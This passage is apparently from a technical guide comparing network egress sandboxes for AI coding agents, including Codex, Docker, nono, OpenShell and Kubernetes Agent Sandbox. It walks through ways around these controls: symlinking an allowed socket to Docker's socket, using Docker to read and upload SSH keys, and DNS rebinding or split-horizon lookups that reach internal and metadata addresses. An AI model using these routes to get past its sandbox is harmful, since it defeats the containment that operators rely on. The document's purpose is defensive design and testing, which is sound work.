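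Codex would benefit from the same division. A developer who gives a local website a name such as `shop.test`, which resolves to 127.0.0.1, currently has to turn on `allow_local_binding` to reach it by that name. That setting also removes the address check for private networks and metadata services. Web browsers already separate loopback from the local network, and MDN's *Local network access* lists a permission for each.

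### How long an exception lasts

A rule in Codex's configuration file stays in force until someone deletes it, so an exception for a one-day task may still be there a year later. Codex also accepts command-line settings that apply to a single session, which are better for a temporary exception. A developer who has already put the rule in the file can remove it while Codex is running, because the proxy reloads the file when it changes. Connections that are already open may continue, since the function checks a destination only when a command requests it.

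In OpenShell, a destination stays approved across restarts until the user destroys the sandbox. NVIDIA warns that each approval widens the sandbox's policy for that whole time. Docker's older tool also saves its rules with the sandbox. With either product, starting each project in a new sandbox removes old exceptions unless someone has copied them into the default policy.

### Unix sockets and the Docker socket

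An address check does not cover Unix sockets, which have a file path instead of an IP address and port. PostgreSQL uses them, and so does Docker's background program, which normally listens on `/var/run/docker.sock`.

Codex has separate rules for Unix sockets, and its proxy refuses them all by default. To use an allowed socket, a command sends the proxy a web request with the socket's path in the `x-unix-socket` header, and the proxy connects to that socket. This works only on macOS. The rule must contain a full path, so a user can open one socket without opening others. In that sense, it is narrower than a `localhost` rule, which opens every port.

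A path can be a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. On a Mac, `/var/run/docker.sock` is often a link to a socket in the user's home folder. The proxy allows a request if the requested path matches the path in the rule as written or if both paths lead to the same file.

Matching on the path can let a command reach the wrong socket if the allowed socket is in a folder that sandboxed commands can write to. OpenAI's README uses the example `/tmp/example.sock`, and Codex's standard workspace profile lets commands write to temporary folders. A hostile command could delete that socket and replace it with a link to Docker's socket. The requested path would still match the rule, and the proxy would follow the link. OpenAI may have a safeguard elsewhere in the code, but users should still keep allowed sockets in a folder that the agent cannot change.

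The setting `dangerously_allow_all_unix_sockets` removes the path check. On macOS, it also produces a Seatbelt rule that covers sockets anywhere in the file system. When a user allows any Unix socket, Codex forces its proxy to listen only on loopback, even if the user has configured it to listen more widely. Otherwise, another computer on the same Wi-Fi network could connect to the proxy and use it to control Docker on the user's laptop.

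OpenAI names Docker as a typical reason to open a socket, but Docker's socket is the riskiest one to open. Any program that can use it can have Docker start a container with access to folders on the laptop. On a Mac, Docker Desktop normally allows containers to be given access to the user's home folder. A hostile package could start a container that reads the user's SSH keys, even if Codex's file rules deny access to them. The container's network traffic would not pass through Codex's proxy, so the package could upload the keys to any site. The container could also use `host.docker.internal` to reach services on the laptop.

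Allowing one exact path thus undoes most of the sandbox's file and network rules. Restricting the port or the program as well would not help, because the danger depends on the request a command sends to Docker. A filter in front of the socket can limit a command to harmless requests, such as listing containers, but a test suite that starts its own containers needs the dangerous request too. Such a suite should run in a virtual machine with a separate copy of Docker, as Docker's agent sandboxes do. If the tests only need a database, the developer can start its container outside the sandbox and allow access to `localhost` instead of the socket. This exposes the laptop's other ports but does not give the sandbox control of Docker.

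## Hostnames that resolve to internal addresses

A rule that allows `git.example.com` doesn't fix the destination address the way an exception for 10.0.0.5 does, because whoever controls the name's DNS record can change the address without touching the laptop or its rules. Developers also have good reasons to use names that resolve to internal addresses, so a sandbox needs a policy for allowed names that resolve to local or private addresses.

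### Approving a name and approving an address

Suppose a user allows `files.example.net` because a build script downloads data from it. The domain's owner, or someone who has broken into the owner's DNS account, changes the record to 169.254.169.254. The next request still matches the allow rule, but a proxy that checks only the name would connect to a metadata service. A stranger who registers the domain after it expires could do the same. With a rule such as `*.example.com`, anyone who can create a subdomain can point it to an internal address.

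Some public hostnames resolve to private addresses by design. nip.io, a free DNS service that developers use for testing, resolves each name to the IP address it contains, so `10.0.0.5.nip.io` resolves to 10.0.0.5. A rule for `*.nip.io` would therefore match a name for every private IPv4 address. Simedw, whose proxy serves agents at the AI company V7, describes the general problem as "the name looks allowed but the IP is not".

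HTTPS solves only part of this problem. A program such as pip checks that the server's certificate contains the hostname it requested, so it would normally reject an internal server that answered for `files.example.net`. But a hostile program can skip that check and use the internal server anyway, and metadata services usually use unencrypted HTTP, which has no certificate to check.

One address can serve many sites, so approving an address does not limit an agent to one hostname. A web server at 10.0.5.20 might host both the company's code and its payroll pages, and use the hostname in the request to determine which to serve. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, warns that its domain allowlist controls the hostname a connection negotiates, but not which site at that address receives the request.

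The link between name and address is even weaker for SSH, which developers often use to download code from a Git server, because an SSH connection does not contain the server's hostname. Docker's current sandbox therefore recovers the name from its own DNS resolver. If two names share an address, this method may not show which one the program meant. Docker (2026) added help text in version 0.54.0 about the limits of hostname blocking when an allowed and a denied host share an address.

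### Legitimate internal names

A company's Git server is the most common case. Developers reach it at `git.example.com`, which resolves to 10.0.5.20. They use the name because the server's certificate and their saved repository links contain it. One task may need several such names. For example, some package registries send the client to a separate server for an access token. In version 0.53.0, released on 11 November 2026, Docker listed support for downloading sandbox add-ons from Artifactory and self-hosted GitLab registries whose token server has a private address.

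Many companies use split-horizon DNS, which gives different answers for the same name inside and outside a network. For example, `git.example.com` might resolve to 10.0.5.20 in the office or on the company VPN, and to a public login gateway elsewhere. Both answers are correct, but a Codex user could run a command successfully at home, connect to the VPN and then have the same command refused under the same rules.

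Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster, gives each service a name such as `orders.shop.svc.cluster.local`. The cluster's DNS server usually resolves this name to a private address. A proxy running inside the cluster receives that address, while a proxy on a laptop usually can't resolve the name.

Web developers also create names for sites on their own machines. Someone building an online shop with a separate administration site might point `shop.test` and `admin.shop.test` to 127.0.0.1 in the hosts file, a list that the computer checks before DNS. The browser then keeps separate cookies and logins for the two sites, as it would on the internet.

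DNS is working as intended in all these cases. The proxy cannot distinguish them from an attack, because in both an allowed name resolves to an internal address. Only the user or the company knows which names should be internal.

### Refusing the name even if the user has allowed it

By default, Codex blocks an allowlisted hostname if it resolves to a local or private address. The owner of an allowed public domain therefore cannot give the agent access to an internal address by pointing the domain at it, provided the proxy recognises the address as internal and the DNS answer does not change between the check and the connection. OpenShell has the same default. NVIDIA explains that allowing a host does not turn off the separate check on the address it resolves to.

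The address check causes problems for people who need internal hostnames. If `git.example.com` resolves to 10.0.5.20, an exact rule for that address does not allow a request for the name, because Codex compares the rule with the requested host, not the resolved address. Requesting 10.0.5.20 directly often fails too, because the server's certificate contains the name rather than the address. The remaining option is `allow_local_binding`, which removes the address check for every name on the allowlist, and Codex has no setting that exempts only `git.example.com`.

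### Letting a name rule skip the address check

Docker's older sandbox took the opposite approach and let explicitly allowed hosts bypass the check against blocked address ranges, according to Docker's documentation of March 2026. A sample log in the same guide shows the default policy blocking requests for `internal.corp.com`. Once the user allowed that name, the proxy would connect without checking whether its address was in a blocked range.

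Docker gives performance as the reason for the exemption. A better reason is that a user who adds an internal server's name has chosen to allow that server, and the rule keeps working if the IT department moves it to another address. The drawback is that the domain's owner can point the allowed name at a different address. Docker's default list of allowed hosts also includes `*.anthropic.com`, so the exemption appears to cover wildcard matches that the user has never considered individually.

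The guide is not fully consistent, because a later passage describes the proxy checking allowed domains against the blocked ranges too. The exemption is more likely, since both the step-by-step account and the `localhost` example support it.

Docker has since deprecated these commands in favour of `sbx`. An older version of Docker's *Default security posture* listed private, loopback and link-local traffic as blocked, in addition to unlisted destinations. The current version omits that sentence and describes one rule for all outbound TCP traffic, which the sandbox blocks unless an explicit rule allows the destination. Docker's *Organization network access policies* lists the checks in order: deny rules, then allow rules, then any approval the company requires. It lists no separate check of the resolved address, so an allowed internal hostname probably still works without an exception for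 its address.

Users can deny address ranges in the current version, and Docker's *Policy concepts* confirms that deny rules override allow rules. It does not specify whether a deny rule for 10.0.0.0/8 blocks an allowed hostname that resolves to an address in that range. Vercel states that denied ranges take precedence over allowed domains in its own sandboxes. Administrators who rely on such a rule in Docker should test it with an allowed hostname that resolves to a harmless internal server.

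Jailoc, Seznam's container tool, looks up each allowed internal name when the container starts and opens the resulting address in the firewall, according to Seznam's *How to allow specific hosts or networks*. If the domain's owner later changes the record, the firewall won't open the new address until the next start. Tensorlake, which sells a competing design, points out that this method breaks when a service changes its addresses, because the firewall keeps blocking the new ones. This is a serious problem for large public sites but a small one for an office Git server, whose address rarely changes.

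### Refusing only link-local and metadata destinations

The filter in version 0.35.0 of nono makes its decision in this order, according to *net_filter.rs*:

1. It refuses 169.254.169.254 and two metadata hostnames, `metadata.google.internal` and `metadata.azure.internal`.
2. It refuses any name with a link-local address among its answers.
3. It accepts the name if the allowlist contains it or a matching wildcard.
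4. It refuses everything else.

No allow rule can override the first two steps. Private addresses can pass, and a comment in the tests gives "enterprise use" as the reason. The fixed rule therefore covers destinations that a coding agent rarely needs, and the user decides whether to allow others, such as a private Git server.

For every other internal address, the allowlist is the only protection. If the owner of `files.example.net` pointed that hostname to a payroll server, the filter would accept the server's address. It would also accept 127.0.0.1, because it doesn't check for loopback.

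The metadata protection also misses AWS's IPv6 metadata address and Alibaba's metadata address, which are not link-local, so an allowed name that resolves to either of them passes. If the allowlist is empty, the filter accepts every name that passes the first two steps, which is the opposite of what Codex does. A user who deleted the last entry to tighten the rules would instead allow almost every name, unless other code in nono prevents it.

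### Requiring both the name and the address

OpenShell can restrict a hostname to its expected address. The `allowed_ips` setting is part of the same policy entry as the hostname, so an entry for `git.example.com` can permit only 10.0.5.20/32. If someone pointed that name to a payroll server at 10.0.5.30, the proxy would refuse the connection. It would also refuse a connection to `files.example.net` at 10.0.5.20, unless that name had its own entry permitting the address.

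This policy uses the most information, and the user has to supply it by finding the server's address and updating the rule when that address changes. A wider range saves work but protects less. With 10.0.0.0/8, protection depends almost entirely on the hostname. NVIDIA blocks loopback whatever the setting contains, so the policy can't allow `shop.test` at 127.0.0.1.

Vercel also accepts both domain and address-range rules, but a request does not have to satisfy both. Allowing 10.0.0.0/8 lets a program connect to any address in that range, whatever hostname it uses.

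### Several answers to one lookup

A hostname can have several addresses, with IPv4 addresses in A records and IPv6 addresses in AAAA records. Suppose `docs.example.com` has a public address and a private one, 10.0.5.30. A proxy could refuse the hostname, use only the public address, or check only the first address DNS returns.

Checking only the first address that DNS returns is a mistake, because DNS servers often rotate the order. The result would vary between requests, and a hostile command could retry until the public address came first. Ignoring the private address is safe if the proxy connects to exactly the address it checked. Codex does not guarantee that, so its early 2026 code refuses the name if any address is non-public. Simedw's proxy also refuses such names, even though it does connect only to the address it checked. If a company lists a public and a private server under one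 name, refusing that name makes both unreachable.

Nono's filter is equally strict about link-local addresses. One of its tests checks that the filter refuses a hostname that resolves to a public address followed by 169.254.0.1. If the second address were the private address 10.0.5.30, the filter would allow the hostname, and the proxy might connect to either address.

A hostname can also have a public IPv4 address and a private IPv6 address. For example, a company might publish a public IPv4 address for its website and a unique local IPv6 address for staff in the office. Many programs try IPv6 first, so a filter that checks only the A record could approve the public address just before the program connects to the private one. Checking both the A and AAAA records prevents this, but a laptop with no working IPv6 connection may then lose access to the site because of an address it couldn't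 have used.

### Failed and slow lookups

Codex blocks a hostname if its lookup fails or times out. Without this rule, an attacker who ran the domain's DNS server could let the first query time out, then return 10.0.0.5 when the proxy looked the name up again to connect.

If a hostname resolves to an empty list of addresses, Nono's filter skips its address check and uses only the name to decide whether to allow the connection. One of its tests confirms that an allowed name passes in this case. According to the code comments, the proxy should connect only to addresses the filter has checked, so an empty list should leave it with nowhere to connect. But if the proxy looked up the name again, it could connect to an unchecked address.

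Blocking a request when its DNS lookup fails can be inconvenient on an unreliable network. If a VPN is reconnecting or the company's DNS server is slow, the first request may fail and an identical one may succeed a few seconds later. The developer may mistake the failure for a missing allow rule and add exceptions that do not help.

A sandbox's own rules can also cause failed lookups. Some container software puts its DNS server at a private address, which a block on private networks would cut off. Seznam therefore opens that address in jailoc on port 53 only, so that the agent can look up names but can't use the server as a general route into the private network. Since version 0.33.0-rc1, Docker's newer tool has deliberately refused to resolve names that the policy denies, which also stops a command from hiding data in those lookups. It exempts loopback names such as `localhost` so that local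 sign-in pages keep working.

### Company proxies that do their own lookup

Many companies send all web traffic through their own proxy. A sandboxed request then goes first through the sandbox's proxy, which applies the agent's rules, and then through the company's proxy, which connects to the site. OpenAI lets Codex use such an upstream proxy by default. Docker's newer tool also follows the operating system's proxy settings unless the user changes them, as Docker's *Configure an upstream proxy* explains.

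If the sandbox's proxy passes on a hostname, the company's proxy has to look it up again. With split-horizon DNS, the two lookups can give different answers:

1. A command asks for `wiki.example.com`, which is on the allowlist.
2. The laptop uses a public DNS server, which returns a public address. The sandbox's check passes.
3. The sandbox's proxy sends the hostname to the company's proxy.
4. The company's proxy uses an internal DNS server, which returns 10.0.5.40, and connects to that address.

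The command has reached an internal server even though every check worked. Address pinning in the sandbox's proxy would help only if the proxy forwarded the checked address instead of the hostname.

Docker's SOCKS5 settings can send the company's proxy either an address (`socks5://`) or a hostname (`socks5h://`). Sending the address is safer here, but it fails for names that only the company's proxy can resolve. It is usually better for a command to send the sandbox's own proxy the hostname, because that proxy needs it to apply its rules.

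Users can also exempt internal hostnames from the company's proxy. Docker's example exempts `*.internal.corp` and 10.0.0.0/8, so the sandbox's proxy connects to those destinations directly.

A stricter company network may not let laptops resolve public names. Codex's local lookup would then fail for every public site, and Codex would block them all under its rule about failed lookups, unless it handles upstream proxies differently. OpenAI does not specify how the two settings interact. The final lookup may take place at the upstream proxy, so companies that use one should make it refuse internal destinations for agents' traffic.

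### Five hostnames under four policies

The table assumes that the user has allowed each hostname by its exact name and that no company proxy is involved. In OpenShell, the entry for `git.example.com` also permits 10.0.5.20/32, the other entries permit no private addresses, and the port and program match.

| Hostname and DNS answer | Codex's default | Docker, March 2026 | nono 0.35.0 | OpenShell |
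|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git.example.com`: 10.0.5.20 | Refuses | Connects | Connects | Connects |
| `shop.test`: 127.0.0.1 | Refuses | Connects | Connects | Refuses |
| `docs.example.com`: a public address and 10.0.5.30 | Refuses | May connect to either | May connect to either | Refuses 10.0.5.30; treatment of the public address unspecified |
| `files.example.net`: 169.254.169.254 | Refuses | Connects | Refuses | Refuses |
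| `old.example.com`: lookup fails | Refuses | Fails without an address | Name passes, but no address to use | Fails without an address |

Most companies would want agents to reach the Git server but not the metadata address. Nono and OpenShell both achieve this, but if `files.example.net` resolved to the payroll server at 10.0.5.30, Nono would allow the connection and OpenShell would block it.

### Choosing a policy

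Codex's default suits a personal laptop. Most people at home need few private hostnames, and nono's narrower rule would protect little there because a laptop normally has no metadata service. Someone who needs a site at `shop.test` can often request it as `localhost` and add an exact rule. In Docker's newer tool, they would request `host.docker.internal` and allow `localhost` with the port number, as Docker's *Develop and test locally* explains.

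On a company network, requiring both the name and the address to match is worth the extra work, because the IT department already knows its servers' addresses. A company that uses Codex on Linux can get a similar result by putting exact internal names on the allowlist, turning on `allow_local_binding`, and using a firewall to limit the proxy to the approved internal servers. The firewall would not tie each name to one server, but a changed DNS record could not redirect requests to the payroll server unless that server was on the firewall's list.

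A hosted service that runs agents for many customers should refuse every internal address, whatever the customer has allowed. A customer's Git server may be at 10.0.5.20 on their office network, but on the provider's network that address could belong to one of the provider's own machines. Simedw's proxy refuses every address that is not globally routable. Sail Research, which hosts sandboxes called Sailboxes, rejects allowlist entries for loopback and link-local addresses. It accepts an entry such as 10.0.0.0/8, but the entry has no effect, which could mislead customers. To reach their own private servers, customers need a network connection on which 10.0.5.20 refers to their machine, such as the one Vercel provides through its Secure Compute service.

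## DNS rebinding and what stops it

Any policy for internal hostnames depends on the proxy connecting to the address it checked. If the proxy looks up a name once for the check and again for the connection, the two lookups can return different addresses. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker changes the hostname's address between the two lookups. The proxy's mistake is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. A program makes the same mistake when it checks a file and then opens it by name, because someone may have replaced the file in between.

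### One name, two answers

Suppose a developer's allowlist contains `*`, and a hostile package requests `files.example.net` through the proxy. The package's author runs the DNS server for that domain and can answer each query differently.

| Stage | What the proxy does | DNS answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Looks up the name | A public address |
| Decision | Classifies the address as public and accepts the request | None needed |
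| Connection | Looks up the name again | 10.0.0.5 |
| Use | Connects to 10.0.0.5 and relays the package's data | None needed |

Both answers are valid DNS. The domain's owner also sets a time to live (TTL), which limits how long other machines may reuse an answer, and can set it to zero. Some DNS resolvers keep answers a little longer anyway, in which case both lookups return the public address and the attack fails. But the package can try again hundreds of times, using a new subdomain each time.

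A DNS rebinding attacker must control a name that the allowlist accepts. Almost nobody controls a name on a list that contains only `pypi.org`, but anyone who owns a domain qualifies if the list contains `*`. A short list of exact names is therefore a good defence, even if the proxy has the flaw that rebinding exploits.

### Rebinding in web browsers

DNS rebinding is much older than coding agents. Under the same-origin policy that browsers follow, a script can read replies only from the site it came from. The browser identifies the site by its protocol, hostname and port, not its IP address. A hostile site could therefore load a script in a visitor's browser, change its own DNS record to 192.168.1.1, and have the script read pages from the visitor's router.

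*Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks*, a 2007 paper by Jackson, Barth and colleagues, reported that DNS rebinding turned browsers into "open network proxies". It estimated that temporarily hijacking 100,000 IP addresses would cost less than $100. Browsers already had a defence called DNS pinning, which kept the first address for a hostname and ignored later changes. The paper found pinning ineffective because plug-ins such as Flash and Java handled their own connections, so one page could use two addresses for the same name.

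Vendors took months to fix the plug-ins. According to the timeline from Stanford Security Lab (2007), the researchers notified them on 28 April, Sun fixed Java on 3 October and Adobe fixed Flash on 3 December. In August the lab released dnswall, a program that removes private addresses from DNS answers. In October a patch added similar protection to dnsmasq, a widely used DNS forwarder.

Filtering DNS answers still works for sandboxes and needs no change to the proxy. If every lookup goes through the filter, it removes 10.0.0.5 from the second answer in the table, and the connection fails. The filter also removes the answers for a company's real internal servers unless the administrator exempts their domains, and it has no effect if the proxy uses a different DNS server.

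Pinning is much easier for a sandbox proxy than for a browser, because the proxy only has to connect to the address it checked. A browser had to keep a hostname pinned to one address for as long as the page stayed open, across plug-ins and repeated connections.

A local web service can defend itself against DNS rebinding in a browser by checking the Host header, which names the requested site. A browser script can't change that header, so the request arrives with the attacker's hostname and the service can reject it. This check doesn't stop a sandboxed command with a CONNECT tunnel, because the command writes its own headers and can set Host to `localhost`.

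### What Codex claims

OpenAI acknowledges that Codex's address check "reduces DNS rebinding risk, but it does not eliminate it". To prevent the attack completely, Codex would have to pass the address it checked to the code that opens the connection. In the early 2026 version, `host_blocked` returns only a decision to allow or refuse the request, so the connection code has to resolve the hostname itself.

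In the README that Zerobox republishes, OpenAI advises users who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower layer of the network, such as a firewall, a company proxy, or rules in a virtual private cloud (VPC, a customer's own network inside a cloud provider).

OpenAI's guide still stated this limit in May 2026. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), an independent guide from June, describes the same check but uses "DNS rebinding" more loosely, for any public hostname that resolves to an internal address. Codex's check normally catches these hostnames. A DNS answer that changes after the check is harder to catch. It is unclear whether a later release has closed this gap, so it is safer to assume that OpenAI's stated limit still applies.

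### Address pinning step by step

Address pinning closes the gap by using one lookup for both the check and the connection. For each request, the proxy should:

1. Compare the hostname with the rules and stop if they don't allow it.
2. Look up the name once and keep every IPv4 and IPv6 address in the answer.
3. Classify every address, then either refuse the request if any of them is internal or discard the internal ones. If no address remains, refuse.
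4. Connect to one of the remaining addresses by number. If that fails, try another from the same list without a new lookup.
5. Keep the original hostname for the Host header and for TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses.
6. Go through all these steps again for every redirect and every new connection.

A program still needs the hostname after the connection opens, to select a site on a shared server and to check the certificate. If it replaced `pypi.org` with an IP address throughout, it would get a certificate error or the wrong site.

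In a CONNECT tunnel, this takes no extra work from the proxy, because the sandboxed program conducts the TLS exchange and already has the name. The proxy in nono works this way. It passes the encrypted data through unread and connects directly to the addresses its filter has checked, trying them in order and allowing 30 seconds for each. The filter accepts an allowed name even if the lookup returned no addresses, but this does no harm here because the proxy then sends an error instead of looking up the name again.

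Pinning guarantees only that the proxy connects to the address it checked. The filter in nono accepts private addresses, so if an allowed domain resolved to 10.0.0.5, the proxy would pin that address and connect to it.

*harn-vm* pins addresses inside its HTTP client by replacing the DNS resolver. The new resolver removes internal addresses, and any in ranges the user has denied, from each answer, and the client can connect only to the addresses that remain. In one test, a name resolves to 127.0.0.1, 8.8.8.8 and 169.254.169.254, and the resolver keeps only 8.8.8.8. Codex would refuse that name altogether, but harn-vm can be more lenient because it never connects to the discarded addresses. Its error message contains the hostname but not the address, so a program can't use failed requests to learn which internal addresses a company uses.

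The core of this replacement is under forty lines of code, which suggests that OpenAI could add something similar. But the filter runs only when the client looks up a name, so it misses URLs that contain an IP address such as 169.254.169.254. Harn-vm has a separate check for URLs, and a program built this way must apply that check to redirects too.

### Redirects

Gitea, a code-hosting program, sends notifications called webhooks to URLs that users choose. On 1 November 2021, its developers limited webhooks to a list of allowed hosts. Nineteen days later they replaced the check because, as a note in Gitea's commit history explains, an attacker could get past the list with a redirect, which is a reply that sends the client to another URL. An allowed server could redirect Gitea to an internal server.

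The new check runs when Gitea opens a connection. Go, the language Gitea uses, lets a program supply a function that receives the numerical address after the DNS lookup and just before the connection. A redirect to a new site leads to a new connection, so the function runs again, as a comment in the source code of Gitea (2021) shows by tracing a redirected request. The check also works for URLs that contain an IP address, which a replacement DNS resolver would miss. Gitea doesn't need to save a list of checked addresses, because it checks each one just before connecting to it.

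Redirects cause less trouble for an ordinary egress proxy. When curl follows one inside the sandbox, it sends the proxy a new request, and the proxy checks the new destination. Redirects are dangerous in tools that fetch pages themselves, including many MCP servers. With UDP over SOCKS5, the proxy has to check every packet, because each one carries its own destination and a program can change it without opening a new connection.

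### When another proxy does the final lookup

Pinning fails if the program that checks the address is not the one that connects to it. Gitea had this problem when administrators sent webhooks through a proxy. Gitea connected to the proxy, so it checked the proxy's address against the list of allowed hosts, and administrators had to add the proxy to that list. According to Gitea's notes on the fix, this opened every port on the proxy's machine to webhooks, while the proxy could still forward requests to any host.

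Gitea now accepts the configured proxy automatically and checks the webhook's real destination against the list before forwarding the request. This checks the hostname but not the final address. According to the current documentation for Gitea's filter, the proxy is responsible for restricting proxied destinations, because it looks up the name and makes the connection.

Codex has the same problem when it forwards requests to a company's upstream proxy. A hostile DNS server can return a public address to the laptop's resolver and 10.0.0.5 to the proxy's resolver, so the attacker doesn't need good timing.

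If Codex forwarded the IP address it had checked instead of the hostname, HTTPS sites would still work, because the hostname travels inside the tunnel. However, a company proxy that filters by domain might reject a request that gives only an IP address. It would be more dependable for the company proxy to pin addresses too.

E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, avoids one of the two lookups. For web traffic on ports 80 and 443, it reads the hostname from the Host header or the TLS exchange and connects to that name itself, ignoring the address that the program in the sandbox used. A customer can turn off DNS in the sandbox and give an allowed name any public address, and the request will still reach the right site. An attacker therefore gains nothing by changing the sandbox's DNS answer, because E2B's own lookup determines where the connection goes.

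E2B's guide doesn't mention checking the IP address that an allowed hostname resolves to. E2B's allow rules also override its deny rules, so customers shouldn't rely on a deny rule for 10.0.0.0/8 to block an allowed hostname that resolves to an address in that range.

### Firewalls and jailoc

A firewall checks the destination address on each outgoing packet, regardless of how many DNS lookups came before or what they returned. In the rebinding example, the proxy would still try to connect to 10.0.0.5, but the firewall would block its packets.

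Seznam's jailoc uses such a firewall without a proxy. Seznam puts the rules that accept traffic, including those for any internal servers the user has allowed, above the rules that drop internal traffic. Linux applies the first rule that matches, so a packet to an allowed server at 10.0.5.20 leaves the container, while one to 10.0.5.30, which the user hasn't allowed, is dropped. The agent lacks the privileges to change the rules, and the container doesn't start if the computer can't enforce them.

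The rules contain no hostnames. Once the user has opened 10.0.5.20 for the company's Git server, the agent can reach it through any name that resolves to that address, including an attacker's. Rebinding remains possible, but only to servers that the agent could already contact.

Jailoc also has a gap that Seznam describes as a deliberate trade-off. The agent can start other containers through its separate Docker daemon, and the firewall rules do not apply to them. A hostile package could start a container and try to reach 10.0.0.5 from it. The ranges Seznam lists are all IPv4, so anyone whose containers have IPv6 should check that something filters IPv6 traffic.

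With Codex, the firewall has to cover the proxy, which normally runs on the laptop under the developer's own account. A rule that blocked 10.0.0.0/8 for the whole laptop would also stop the developer's browser and email client from reaching the office network. A Linux firewall can limit a rule to one user account, but the proxy would then need its own account. It is usually simpler to run Codex and its proxy together in a container or virtual machine and filter all traffic leaving it. OpenAI publishes an example development container with a firewall that allows only listed destinations.

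If the attacker changes the DNS answer to 127.0.0.1, the proxy connects to its own machine, so no packet reaches the office firewall, the cloud network or the company proxy. Of the measures in OpenAI's README, only a firewall on the same machine can stop this. Moving the proxy into a container also helps, because its loopback address then leads to the container instead of the developer's database.

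### Network namespaces and cloud security groups

A separate network namespace stops a command from connecting directly to internal addresses, but it does not restrict a proxy outside the namespace. In the "proxied" mode of the sandbox in katosh's *network filter*, commands run in a namespace with no network and can reach only a proxy on the host, through Unix sockets. The proxy refuses private, loopback, link-local and metadata addresses when a command asks for a connection. If that check had a rebinding flaw, the namespace would not help, because the proxy would make the connection from the host's network. Giving the proxy its own namespace, with a firewall at the exit, would block that connection.

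A cloud provider can filter a machine's traffic outside the machine, where even a command that gained full control of the machine could not change the rules. AWS's filters, called security groups, suit a sandbox that needs a few known addresses. They are awkward for one that needs the whole public internet except private networks, because they contain only rules that allow traffic. The administrator can't write "everything except 10.0.0.0/8" and has to list all the ranges around that block instead.

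Allowing every IPv4 address except those in 10.0.0.0/8 takes eight ranges, one for each fixed bit of the prefix. The largest covers half the address space, the next a quarter, and so on down to the neighbouring /8. Leaving out all three private IPv4 ranges takes 31. An AWS network access control list can contain deny rules, so it needs only three of those and one rule that allows the rest. But it applies only to traffic that enters or leaves a subnet, so it doesn't protect other machines in the same subnet.

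Security groups also do not filter requests to AWS's metadata service. An administrator who relies on security groups has to disable that service or block access to it with a firewall on the machine.

### Kubernetes network policies

In Kubernetes, a pod is a group of one or more containers that share an address. A network policy lists the addresses that certain pods may contact. Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project that Google also offers in its cloud, applies a network policy by default. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*, this policy lets sandboxes reach the public internet, but not private IPv4 ranges, the cluster's DNS or the metadata range.

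In *feat*, vicentefb (2026) proposed this default, explaining that the project created no policy unless the user wrote one and that a sandbox might be able to scan other pods. The proposed policy allows all IPv4 addresses except the three private ranges and 169.254.0.0/16, and all IPv6 addresses except fc00::/7. Because the sandbox cannot reach the cluster's DNS, it uses public DNS servers at 8.8.8.8 and 1.1.1.1. An attacker's domain can still resolve to 10.0.0.5 through those servers, but the policy blocks the connection.

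Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* also describes a rule that stops a sandbox from sharing its host's network namespace. Without this rule, a sandbox could use the host's `localhost` services and the host's route to the metadata service.

The proposed policy omits the shared carrier range, 100.64.0.0/10, which some clusters use for their pods. A reviewer noted that clusters may use non-standard ranges and suggested detecting them automatically. Vicentefb replied that administrators of such clusters can write their own policy, and added a note to the project's README. Leaving this to administrators is reasonable, but it protects only clusters whose administrators read the note. Automatic detection would be safer, and the cluster's configuration normally contains the ranges it would need.

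A policy can also fail to apply. Kubernetes uses labels to select the pods a policy covers, and vicentefb found that a label mismatch had left sandboxes started in advance outside the default policy. Enforcement also depends on the cluster's network plug-in. SCS, a project that writes standards for cloud providers, points out that some plug-ins, such as Flannel, ignore network policies, so an administrator can create a policy without getting an error even though it blocks nothing.

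Ordinary Kubernetes network policies only add permissions. If a second policy selects the same pod and allows 10.0.0.0/8, the pod can connect there even though Agent Sandbox blocks that range by default.

Newer kinds of policy can deny traffic and also contain domain names, so DNS answers again affect what the filter allows. Kubernetes' *Admin Network Policy (ANP)* explains that the filter checks IP addresses and uses a cache of DNS answers to match them with names. If a policy allows `*.example.com` and that domain's DNS server returns 10.0.0.5, the filter could allow traffic to 10.0.0.5. A rule that denies private ranges should therefore take priority over any rule that allows a domain name.

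### Two layers in METR's Hawk

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, runs its tests on a system called Hawk, which uses both a proxy and network policies. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox in Hawk's "strict" setting usually reaches named websites through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy does not connect to private, loopback, link-local or other reserved addresses. The proxy looks up only IPv4 addresses. This removes the problem of a name with a public IPv4 address and an internal IPv6 one, but the few sites that have only IPv6 return an error.

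The proxy also opens its own encrypted connection to each site and verifies the certificate, so a hostile command can't skip this check the way it could in a CONNECT tunnel. If a rebinding attack directed the proxy to an internal server over HTTPS, the connection would fail because the server would have no valid certificate for the attacker's hostname.

A separate cluster-wide policy blocks sandboxes from the main internal networks and from two AWS credential addresses, 169.254.169.254 and 169.254.170.23. It applies to every pod in the sandbox namespaces, whatever its labels, which avoids the mistake vicentefb found. Address filters in proxies have had enough bugs, including Cloudflare's error with mapped addresses, to justify this second layer even where the proxy pins addresses.

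### What address blocks miss

Pinning and firewalls both depend on a list of internal addresses, so neither stops a hostname from resolving to an internal service whose public address isn't on the list. Administrators can add the addresses they know about. For example, Archestra's platform for running agents and MCP servers blocks Azure's 168.63.129.16 even when the user selects "unrestricted" network access.

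Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls and Private Service Connect with sandboxes* describes a comparable case, in which customers can give sandboxes private access to Google's services. One such route uses 199.36.153.4/30, four addresses outside all the private ranges, so Agent Sandbox's default policy would treat them as part of the public internet. A sandbox would still need credentials to read a company's files there, so the exposure is smaller than with an open database.

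A service on the public internet can also be effectively internal if it grants access based on a company's public IP address. METR notes that all traffic from a Hawk deployment leaves through one shared address. If a supplier's website admits anyone who connects from that address, a sandbox with open internet access can get in too. Blocking private ranges would not prevent this, but sending sandbox traffic out through a different public address would.

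Administrators should test these blocks, because a mistyped range or label may produce no error. They can point a hostname at a harmless internal web server, allow that name, request a page from inside the sandbox and check the server's log for the request. An open port alone is weak evidence that a block has failed, because in E2B and some Hawk sandboxes a connection can appear to succeed before the system has decided whether to allow it.

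A hostname that always resolves to the same internal address does not test for rebinding. Codex would pass that test because the address is already internal when Codex checks it. Finding out whether a proxy pins addresses requires reading the code that opens the connection or running a test DNS server that changes its answer between lookups.

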